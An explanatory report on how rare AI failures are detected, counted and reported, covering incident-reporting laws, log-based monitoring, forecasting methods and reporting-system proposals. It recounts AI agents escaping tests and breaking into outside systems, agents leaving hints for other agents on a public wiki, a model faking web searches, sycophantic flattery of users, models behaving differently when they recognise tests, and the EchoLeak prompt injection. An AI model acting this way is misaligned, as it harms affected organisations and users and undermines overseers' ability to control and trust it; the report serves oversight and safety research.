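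California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or bodily injury, caused either by an outsider gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

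A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident.

A harm to a single person can qualify under each of these laws, but only if it is of the right kind:

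| Law | Position in December 2026 | One person's harm that would qualify | One that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | A user dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | An agent deletes a user's holiday photographs |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In effect postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | A gas network's control system fails and seriously injures a resident | The same failure, if an engineer stops it in time |
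| California, SB 53 | In force | An agent escapes its developer's control and injures someone | A user dies after following a chatbot's medical advice |
| New York and Illinois | In force from the beginning of 2027 | As in California | As in California |

No court has tested these readings of the definitions. The false drug entry in the Australian patient's record would almost certainly not meet the American definitions. In the EU, a lawyer could perhaps argue that the entry infringed her right to accurate data.

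The medical-advice case would require a report in Europe but not in California, because the chatbot was under its developer's control the whole time. Even in Europe, the provider must first hear of the death and then accept that its model may have been responsible. Under Article 73, the duty to report begins once the provider has established a link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the report is due no later than fifteen days after the provider learns of the incident. The Commission has tried to make providers of general-purpose models more willing to report by stating in the instructions for its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

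A near miss does not count as a serious incident in Europe, however many users experience it. The draft guidance on Article 73 lists misclassifications and sharp drops in accuracy as examples of malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, but a provider would have to report them only if they led to one of the listed harms. If a chatbot gave a thousand people a dangerous dosage, its provider would not have to report this until someone took that dose and was harmed. None of these laws requires regular figures on minor failures or product use.

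In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the draft for also assuming that an incident involves a single system and a single event. Several AI agents can cause harm together when none of them has malfunctioned, and many small errors can add up to a large one. They also objected that users, academics and campaigners had no structured way to report incidents.

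The EU has since opened two reporting channels, one for whistleblowers inside technology companies and one for users to report illegal conduct in confidence, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). California's law also provides for reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents. Neither the EU's channels nor California's is equivalent to Britain's Yellow Card, which accepts reports from people who don't know whether anyone broke a law.

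### How the 2026 agent incidents came to light

During 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) repeatedly broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. These incidents show how soon outsiders learn of a failure that is serious and leaves electronic traces, although they were not one-in-a-million harms to single users.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July. It said so publicly on 21 July (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express's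 *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Four days from the victim's announcement to the developer's discovery is quick. However, an OpenAI team had seen models in testing reach the open internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* takes these dates from OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company published them on 26 August. No outsider could have known about the earlier escapes before then.

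The Australian case went worse. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general enquiries inbox. The press had reported the breach by 23 September, so the breach and its discovery must date from August or earlier. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

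Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. The public learned of this nearly two months later, after The Wall Street Journal asked Google for comment. Fischer and Presta, who also report the Australian delay, don't make clear whether the two months began with the intrusions or with Google's discovery of them. This matters because a company that hasn't noticed a failure needs better monitoring, while one that has noticed needs a deadline for reporting it.

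Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a public German site for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four outside security researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, or about 280 edits a day. On 7 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

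These failures were in some ways unusually easy to detect. A company such as Hugging Face has security staff and server logs, and wiki edits stay on record. A patient with a false entry in her medical notes has no such staff or logs to help her find it. If news of a break-in can take a month or two to become public, less noticeable failures may never become public. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the developers, since a company can reasonably want to know what happened before it alarms a government. But the FDA requires vaccine makers to report serious adverse events within fifteen days, even if they don't yet know the cause.

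Legal deadlines probably would not have made much difference. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so the first two parts of California's definition do not apply.

European law is more open to argument. A break-in without serious harm to property or infrastructure may not be a serious incident, although the Commission's non-binding guidelines say that the term includes cybersecurity breaches. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably removes the duty to report the attack, and OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was never released. The argument seems weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

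A Commission official took the opposite view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading is practical because an escaped agent does the same damage whether or not its developer has put it on sale. It may also lead to the first court cases over the Act.

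### The EU's inquiry

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information at the end of that month. In one set, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external testing and how they monitor models after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

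OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents about the incidents voluntarily. The Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the matter as an investigation of both companies. On 9 October, the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

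Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that all the companies had answered the first requests and that her staff were analysing the replies. She did not describe their contents. Three days earlier, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

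Virkkunen said the companies had been filing reports, but that the reports were incomplete. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought that companies, not only these two, were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. If she is right, even an honest company would send incomplete reports, and stricter deadlines would not help until it monitored its agents better.

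Her first question was how many incidents there had been. For cars, NHTSA gets that information every quarter under its early warning rules. The AI Office has to ask each company separately, but it can seek fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and it can evaluate a model itself if the information is still insufficient. By 16 November it had enough material to present a review of incidents to the Act's advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

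## Searching developers' own logs for rare AI failures

AI companies hold the best evidence of how many incidents they have had, so the European Commission has to ask them. Their *usage logs*, which record conversations and agent actions, cover nearly every use of products that run on the companies' own servers, including the uses that nobody complained about. Drug regulators have nothing comparable, since even the Vaccine Safety Datalink covers only about 3% of Americans.

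Logs avoid two weaknesses of voluntary reports. They include failures that users never noticed, and they let the developer count all conversations, which it needs to calculate a failure rate. But someone still has to find the failures among a billion stored conversations.

### From stored conversations to a confirmed failure

The search usually begins with a classifier, a program that checks whether each conversation fits a written description, such as "the assistant encouraged self-harm". The description serves as the case definition. Most such classifiers are now language models, so they can read far more conversations than human staff could, but they search only for failures that someone has thought to describe.

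Clustering, or grouping similar conversations, can help find failures that nobody has described. *Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's system for this, which lets staff see patterns across millions of conversations without reading private chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of the system's privacy, describes the steps. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, usually of what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. The system then drops groups with few conversations, for example fewer than 50, and another model checks the remaining summaries for personal information.

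Dropping small groups protects users but can also hide rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, finding 50 cases would take a sample of about 50 million. Even then, the cases might not be grouped together, because 50 wrong dosages could be spread across questions about 50 different drugs. Anthropic also runs a separate version of Clio for safety work. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, a small number of authorised staff can trace that version's results back to individual accounts.

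Once reviewers agree that something went wrong in a suspicious conversation, engineers can try to replay it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may fail once and then succeed many times. If 100 replays produce no failure, the 3/n rule shows only that this conversation fails less than about 3% of the time.

The replay has to use the same version of the model with the same settings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators need for this:

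| Kind of record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | The user's messages, the developer's standing instructions, web pages and other outside text, the model's written reasoning, its answers and actions, and the times |
| System records | The exact version, recent changes, and the settings that control randomness |
| Tool records | The version of each tool, what the agent did with it, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

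Their example of a flaw investigated without such records is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal a user's confidential data. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell from public information whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations call for different fixes, and the model's written reasoning might show which is right.

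Agents are especially hard to replay because websites and files change. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, in which a language model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. A second model, asked to pick the real session from each pair, chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. An investigator needs more than a plausible session, though, because the imitation could differ from the original in the small detail that caused the failure.

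### A million false alarms

Suppose a developer has a billion conversations and one in a million contains a certain failure. A classifier catches 99% of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.99 = 990 \text{ real cases}$$

$$999{,}999{,}000 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only about one flagged conversation in 1,011 is a real failure. At a minute each, reading them all would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. A second classifier with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged conversations, makes an enormous difference if its mistakes are independent of the first one's:

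| Filters | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in a million |
| One | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Two | 980 | 1,000 | About half |
| Three | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |

A reviewer could read everything still flagged after the second filter in 33 hours. But two language models are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a novelist's request for help with a suicide scene, for example. If a tenth of the first filter's false alarms are of a kind that the second always flags too, about 101,000 false alarms remain and only 1% of the flagged conversations are real cases.

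A better second filter would use a different kind of evidence, such as a complaint from the user. It could miss most real cases and still be useful. If users complain after 10% of real failures but after only one in 10,000 false alarms, filtering by complaints would leave 99 real cases and 100 false ones.

Finding a failure also takes much less work than measuring how often it happens. With one filter, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 flagged conversations, roughly a month's work, to find ten real cases. The reviewer might recognise a pattern from ten similar cases.

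A single filter is much less useful for spotting a change in the failure rate. Suppose an old and a new version of a model each handle 500 million conversations, and the failure rate doubles from one to two per million. The first filter flags about 500,500 conversations for the old version and 501,000 for the new one. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 1,000, so a difference of 500 doesn't reveal the doubling. After a second independent filter, the counts are 990 and 1,480. They differ by 490, while chance would typically produce a difference of only about 50.

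### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
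| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the figure for users includes only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap because one person can show several signs. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the first two rows at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had.

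OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers a lot, and that its estimates might change materially. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000, or 0.01%. At that frequency, the invented classifier above would produce ten false alarms for every real case and flag 0.11% of all messages. OpenAI's method must therefore make fewer false alarms or correct for them, but the announcement gives no error rates. If the 0.01% is an uncorrected count, a false-positive rate of 0.005% would mean half the flagged messages were mistakes.

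The figures describe users, not harm from the product. Some of these people would have been in crisis even without ChatGPT, and the announcement includes no comparison group or earlier figures that might show whether ChatGPT made things worse. For most of them, it may have made no difference or helped.

A count of bad answers would be closer to a failure rate. OpenAI said that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced answers that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80%, but it did not say how common they had been. Psychiatrists and psychologists working with the company compared more than 1,800 answers and judged that the new model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesirable ones than the older GPT-4o. They agreed only 71 to 77% of the time. Two coin tosses would match half the time, so the experts shared a standard but applied it quite differently.

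Williams and colleagues later published absolute rates for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. Per 100,000 answers, automated graders found 3.7 that broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm, 5.2 on mental health and 32.1 on emotional reliance. Even the lowest of these rates is 37 times one in a million.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

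Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests and an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Both looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test liked it.

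An A/B test is similar to a randomised drug trial, and this one failed because it measured the wrong outcome. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so flattery probably improved the result. OpenAI suspects that using those ratings to train the update also helped cause the flattery. Other changes, which had each looked harmless alone, may have added to it.

By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's internal monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. An engineer replaying a conversation from that week would need to know which instructions the model had at the time.

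This failure was common, and it still got through every formal check. OpenAI presumably had the trial users' conversations, but it would have needed a definition of flattery to search them. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

Developers would rather find a rare failure before release than search for it afterwards. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in large deployments from a few hundred test requests. They start from the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a particular request produces the bad behaviour each time the model answers it. A request that produces it once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly look safe if tested only once.

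Most of the danger comes from the worst requests, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

If the scores follow a common pattern called a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a straight line. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. In this invented example, the proportion is a third:

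| Number of requests | Probability for the worst request | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$ | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$ | 1 in 60 |

The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 requests, and the others are predictions from the line. A developer could therefore expect failures without having seen one.

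Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, and checked the forecasts against four Anthropic models. For most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of that answer.

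The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% of forecasts must therefore have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Many of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

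In a smaller test, the researchers came closer to real use by sampling complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues simulated deployments that were at most a thousand times as large as their tests. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, though they suggest that forecasts for billions of requests would need only slightly more extrapolation than they tested. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do.

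Two studies from 2026 estimate rare probabilities without extrapolating. In one, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from a deliberately unsafe model and correct for how much less likely the real model is to give them. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each such answer is 5,000 times less likely from the real model, the real probability is one in 10,000. This method can estimate probabilities that low from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. The result applies to one request at a time, so a developer would still need to know how often users make such requests.

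In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare responses in stages. They find the requests that produce the most extreme responses, search similar requests for even more extreme ones, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. Six stages that each keep a tenth of the requests would reach a probability of one in a million. They tested the method on extremely long and repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 requests. But their software builds requests from tokens (words and fragments of words) instead of taking them from real conversations, and they warn that the probabilities are not estimates of how often users would encounter the behaviour.

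### Replaying real conversations on a new model

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, made their test requests realistic by taking them from logs. They took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next answer. Automated graders counted the bad answers, and the researchers compared the resulting predictions with real use after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four models.

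Realistic requests matter because models can often recognise an artificial test and may behave differently in one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with only about 5% of real conversations.

The researchers predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. They fixed these predictions after the model's release but before they looked at the results. Across the three models with predictions, most estimates were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was about as accurate overall, because many rates had hardly changed. Where a rate had changed by at least half, replaying conversations gave the better estimate in 8 of 11 cases.

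The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, 21 times as many. They blame differences between the replay software and the real product. Calculator hacking is also their best evidence that replay can uncover a failure nobody has defined. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and their automated review would have found it before that model's release, but they established this only afterwards and for one fairly common behaviour.

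The researchers wanted each new kind of failure to appear at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 conversations, they could be confident of this only for failures that occur in at least one in 35,000 answers (0.003%). The same rule would require 20 million conversations for a one-in-a-million failure. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. If each has ten conversations a week, as assumed earlier, they produce 20 million in about 17 minutes, so OpenAI has enough data. It would still have to pay for 20 million new answers and for another model to grade them, and that model would have to recognise the failure.

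Outsiders can use the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations on three models. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for old conversations. However, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing a one-in-a-million failure.

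### What the logs leave out

A chatbot's log doesn't show what the user does after the conversation ends. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the developer cannot tell from the log whether the user took it. The user may stop writing because they died or because they lost interest. For many harms, the developer can therefore count dangerous answers but not injuries, whereas a drug regulator starts with reports of injuries and has to work out what caused them.

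Delayed harms are even harder to find, because developers delete logs. In 2025, Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its rules, according to Ezell and colleagues. A patient who connects an injury with a chatbot's advice six months later may find the conversation no longer exists. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or more serious, for instance when an agent can spend a user's money. But longer storage also leaves more private conversations for hackers and governments to obtain.

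Developers don't have logs of every conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved business customers contracts under which they store nothing by default, and when people run a model on their own computers, its developer receives no logs. Some of the logs that developers do have may be off limits for research. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, software developers who connect to the models directly, users who had refused to let OpenAI use their data, and conversations with attached files. A failure that occurs mainly when people upload medical test results would not have appeared in their study.

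The developer also decides what to search for and what to publish. Ezell and colleagues argue that companies have poor incentives to share some of what they find, and the new reporting laws don't require them to report failure rates regularly. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its 21-fold error, but its own models graded the answers, and outsiders can't check the grades against the private conversations.

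Anthropic has let some outside researchers study how people use Claude. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the researchers received counts, percentages and descriptions of groups of conversations, but no messages. Anthropic reviewed every description before sharing it and withheld results for small groups. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would appear, on average, less than once in 750,000, and the privacy rules would have removed any case that did appear.

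## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A developer can search its logs for rare failures, but outsiders know only what it chooses or is required to publish. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that governments collect reports on AI as they do on drugs and cars. Much of what made those systems work would also work for AI, although chatbots differ from vaccines in ways that change some of the calculations.

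### Proposals for an AI reporting system

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 existing reporting systems and proposes a two-tier system for the United States. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. Users, and businesses that build on the models, could report anything less serious. The list would start short because broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports, and regulators could lengthen it as they learned more.

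NHTSA's hurried first reading of complaints supports the worry about the volume of reports. But a short list of known dangers is a poor way to find new ones. Nobody had TTS on such a list at the start of 2021, and American doctors reported it partly because they had to report every serious event after vaccination, whatever they thought the cause was.

That rule would not work for a chatbot. Most people have a vaccine once or twice, but many use a chatbot every day, so almost anything that happens to them happens soon after use. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose three in 1,000 of them die each year, which is a guess at the rate for a fairly young population:

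$$\frac{1.2\times10^{9} \times 0.003}{52} \approx 69{,}000 \text{ deaths a week}$$

A duty to report every death within a week of chatbot use would hide the few deaths a chatbot had contributed to among tens of thousands of coincidental ones. The duty would therefore have to be limited to deaths where the reporter had some reason to suspect the chatbot, and many real cases would then go unreported.

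*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, and Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) give much the same advice as Gailmard and colleagues. This agreement means less than it seems to, because Gailmard and Spence worked on all three.

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) applies five drug safety practices to AI in healthcare: new studies after approval, case reports, standard terminology, tests of causation, and public information about known harms. A case report would give the exact version of the system, the software around it and the sequence of events before the error. Something like a package leaflet would list known failures by frequency. In European drug information, the rarest category of side effect is "very rare", which means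 it affects fewer than one person in 10,000. A one-in-a-million harm is a hundred times rarer than that cutoff.

Their most useful borrowing is a way to test what caused a harm. Doctors sometimes stop a suspect drug to see whether a reaction goes away, or give it again to see whether the reaction returns, which they call rechallenge. Balendran and colleagues propose re-running an AI system under the conditions in which it failed, then removing its components one at a time. An engineer can repeat a failed conversation a thousand times without hurting anyone, but a doctor would not lightly give a second dose to someone who had nearly died of TTS.

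Public health offers another model. Officials in an epidemic have to act before case counts are reliable, so they often assign the disease to a phase. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines six phases for each type of AI harm: no known cases, rare, expanding quickly, common and uncontrolled, common but controlled, and rare because the controls work. Measures would differ by phase, from simple monitoring to compulsory reports and audits.

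They also tested whether press coverage is enough to assign a phase. For self-driving cars in California, they compared entries in the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report to the state. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). When the researchers used each source separately to sort the months into phases, the results agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The paper says the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates it gives span only 74. This discrepancy is unlikely to change the conclusion that press coverage is not enough.

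Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases and treat the counts as one source among several. To demonstrate this, they read the press reports and picked out three turning points, including the start and end of Cruise's operations in California. Their demonstration is weak evidence that a panel of experts would succeed with an unfamiliar technology, because the researchers already knew the companies' history and had the state's data.

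### Accident investigation as an alternative

Aviation investigators learn a great deal from single accidents, and some people who want AI incident reporting prefer aviation as a model. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by Dixon and Frase for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and a channel for the public and journalists. It also proposes an independent agency to investigate the root causes of major incidents, as transport accident boards do.

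The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it has no earlier approvals of its own to defend. Pilots can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. In return, they receive some immunity from penalties, including licence suspension.

The GM ignition switch case supports having an independent board investigate individual incidents. With the power to demand GM's records, such a board could have started from any one of the three wrecked Cobalts that crash investigators had examined by early 2010, without knowing how many cars were defective. Takata's early airbag ruptures show why the board should be independent. Takata investigated them itself and dismissed the first two as anomalies.

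But an accident investigation begins only after someone notices an accident. Nobody would have sent a team to investigate a single heart attack in a patient who took rofecoxib, and no examination of that patient could have shown whether the drug was responsible. Accident boards are the better model for failures that people notice and that leave evidence of their cause, but an increase in something that happens anyway can be detected only by counting.

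### Two imagined failures

Suppose a coding agent, which writes and runs software for a customer, deletes a database that nobody asked it to touch. This happens in one session in a million, and customers run ten million sessions a week, so about ten customers lose a database each week. If a tenth of those customers complain, the developer has an 88% chance of receiving at least three complaints within five weeks.

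Three reports of an AI agent deleting a customer's database should be enough to detect the problem. The customers know which program was running, and the logs show what they asked for and the command that destroyed the data. People also delete their own databases by mistake, but their logs contain no unrequested command from an agent. That command distinguishes the few unusual cases from the many ordinary ones, as a low platelet count does for TTS. Detection would be harder if the agent deleted one rarely used file, because the customer might not notice for six months, and the developer may have deleted the log by then.

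Now suppose that a chatbot sometimes tells people with high blood pressure that they can safely stop taking their tablets. Ten million such people use it. One in 200 would have a stroke within a year anyway, and the bad advice raises the average risk by 2%:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 0.02 = 1{,}000 \text{ extra strokes a year}$$

These 1,000 extra strokes would be far more harm than the 60 confirmed cases of TTS after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but probably nobody would notice them, because the total would only rise from 50,000 to 51,000. If one family in a thousand mentioned the chatbot in a report, there would be 51 reports instead of 50, and a count of that size typically varies by about seven by chance alone.

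Complete medical records would not help much either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% rise in the stroke rate, researchers would have to follow nearly eight million users for a year, along with as many similar people who did not use the chatbot. No other difference between the groups could change the stroke rate by even 1 or 2%, and observational studies usually can't match groups that closely. A trial of 2,586 people was able to detect rofecoxib's harm only because the drug nearly doubled the risk.

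| | TTS | Agent deletes data | Rofecoxib | Bad advice on tablets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it happens anyway | Extremely rarely | Rarely, once the log is checked | Often in older people | Often in older people |
| Time between use and harm | Usually under three weeks | Usually minutes or days | No fixed interval | Perhaps months |
| Distinctive sign | Low platelet count | Unrequested command in the log | None | None |
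| Would the victim suspect the product? | Often | Nearly always | Rarely | Rarely |
| Most practical evidence | Case reports and an antibody test | Complaints and logs | A randomised trial | Doctors' grading of answers |

The chatbot differs from the drug in the last cell, because its developer doesn't have to count strokes if doctors can recognise the advice that leads to them. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong answers to this question from 1% to 3%. Doctors who graded 1,000 answers from each version would find about 10 wrong ones from the old version and 30 from the new, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Outsiders can also put the question to the chatbot in an afternoon, whereas nobody outside Merck could have tested rofecoxib for heart attacks that quickly. But developers and outsiders will find the problem this way only if they think to ask about blood pressure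 tablets.

### Counting uses, versions and cases

Rates of harm from AI have no agreed denominator. Developers could count users, conversations, messages, tasks or hours, and the choice changes the rate. OpenAI's estimate for signs of psychosis or mania was seven times as high per user as per message, and Takata's airbag ruptures were far more frequent per deployment than per inflator. The right unit depends on who is using the rate, and a developer could easily publish rates in several units.

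Outsiders have no figure at all for how much AI systems are used. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, gave developers an average score of 15% for openness about how people use their models and with what effects. For deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked it on GitHub, a site where people share code. Bookmarks measure programmers' interest, which may have little to do with how many fake videos people make.

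Models also change much faster than drugs. A smaller product with ten million conversations a week, a one-in-a-million failure and a reporting rate of 1% would generate about one report every ten weeks. If the developer replaces the model every six weeks and restarts the count each time, a given version has only about a 2% chance of receiving three reports.

Analysts don't have to start again with each new version, though. They can pool data from different versions until they have evidence that the failure rate has changed, and when OpenAI compared its models, it found that many failure rates hardly changed from one to the next. A new version can also help establish a cause. Withdrawing an update and then restoring it is much like stopping and restarting a drug in millions of patients at once. If complaints stop and then return, that is evidence that the update caused them.

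This works only if every report includes the version. A developer that changes a chatbot's standing instructions without changing the product name creates the same confusion GM did when it kept the old part number for its stiffer ignition switch.

Defining a case is harder. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a failure that recurs should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. Vehicle regulators have a workable answer. They treat the defect as a single problem and count its crashes separately. An AI regulator could open one file for the deletion fault and list every lost database in it.

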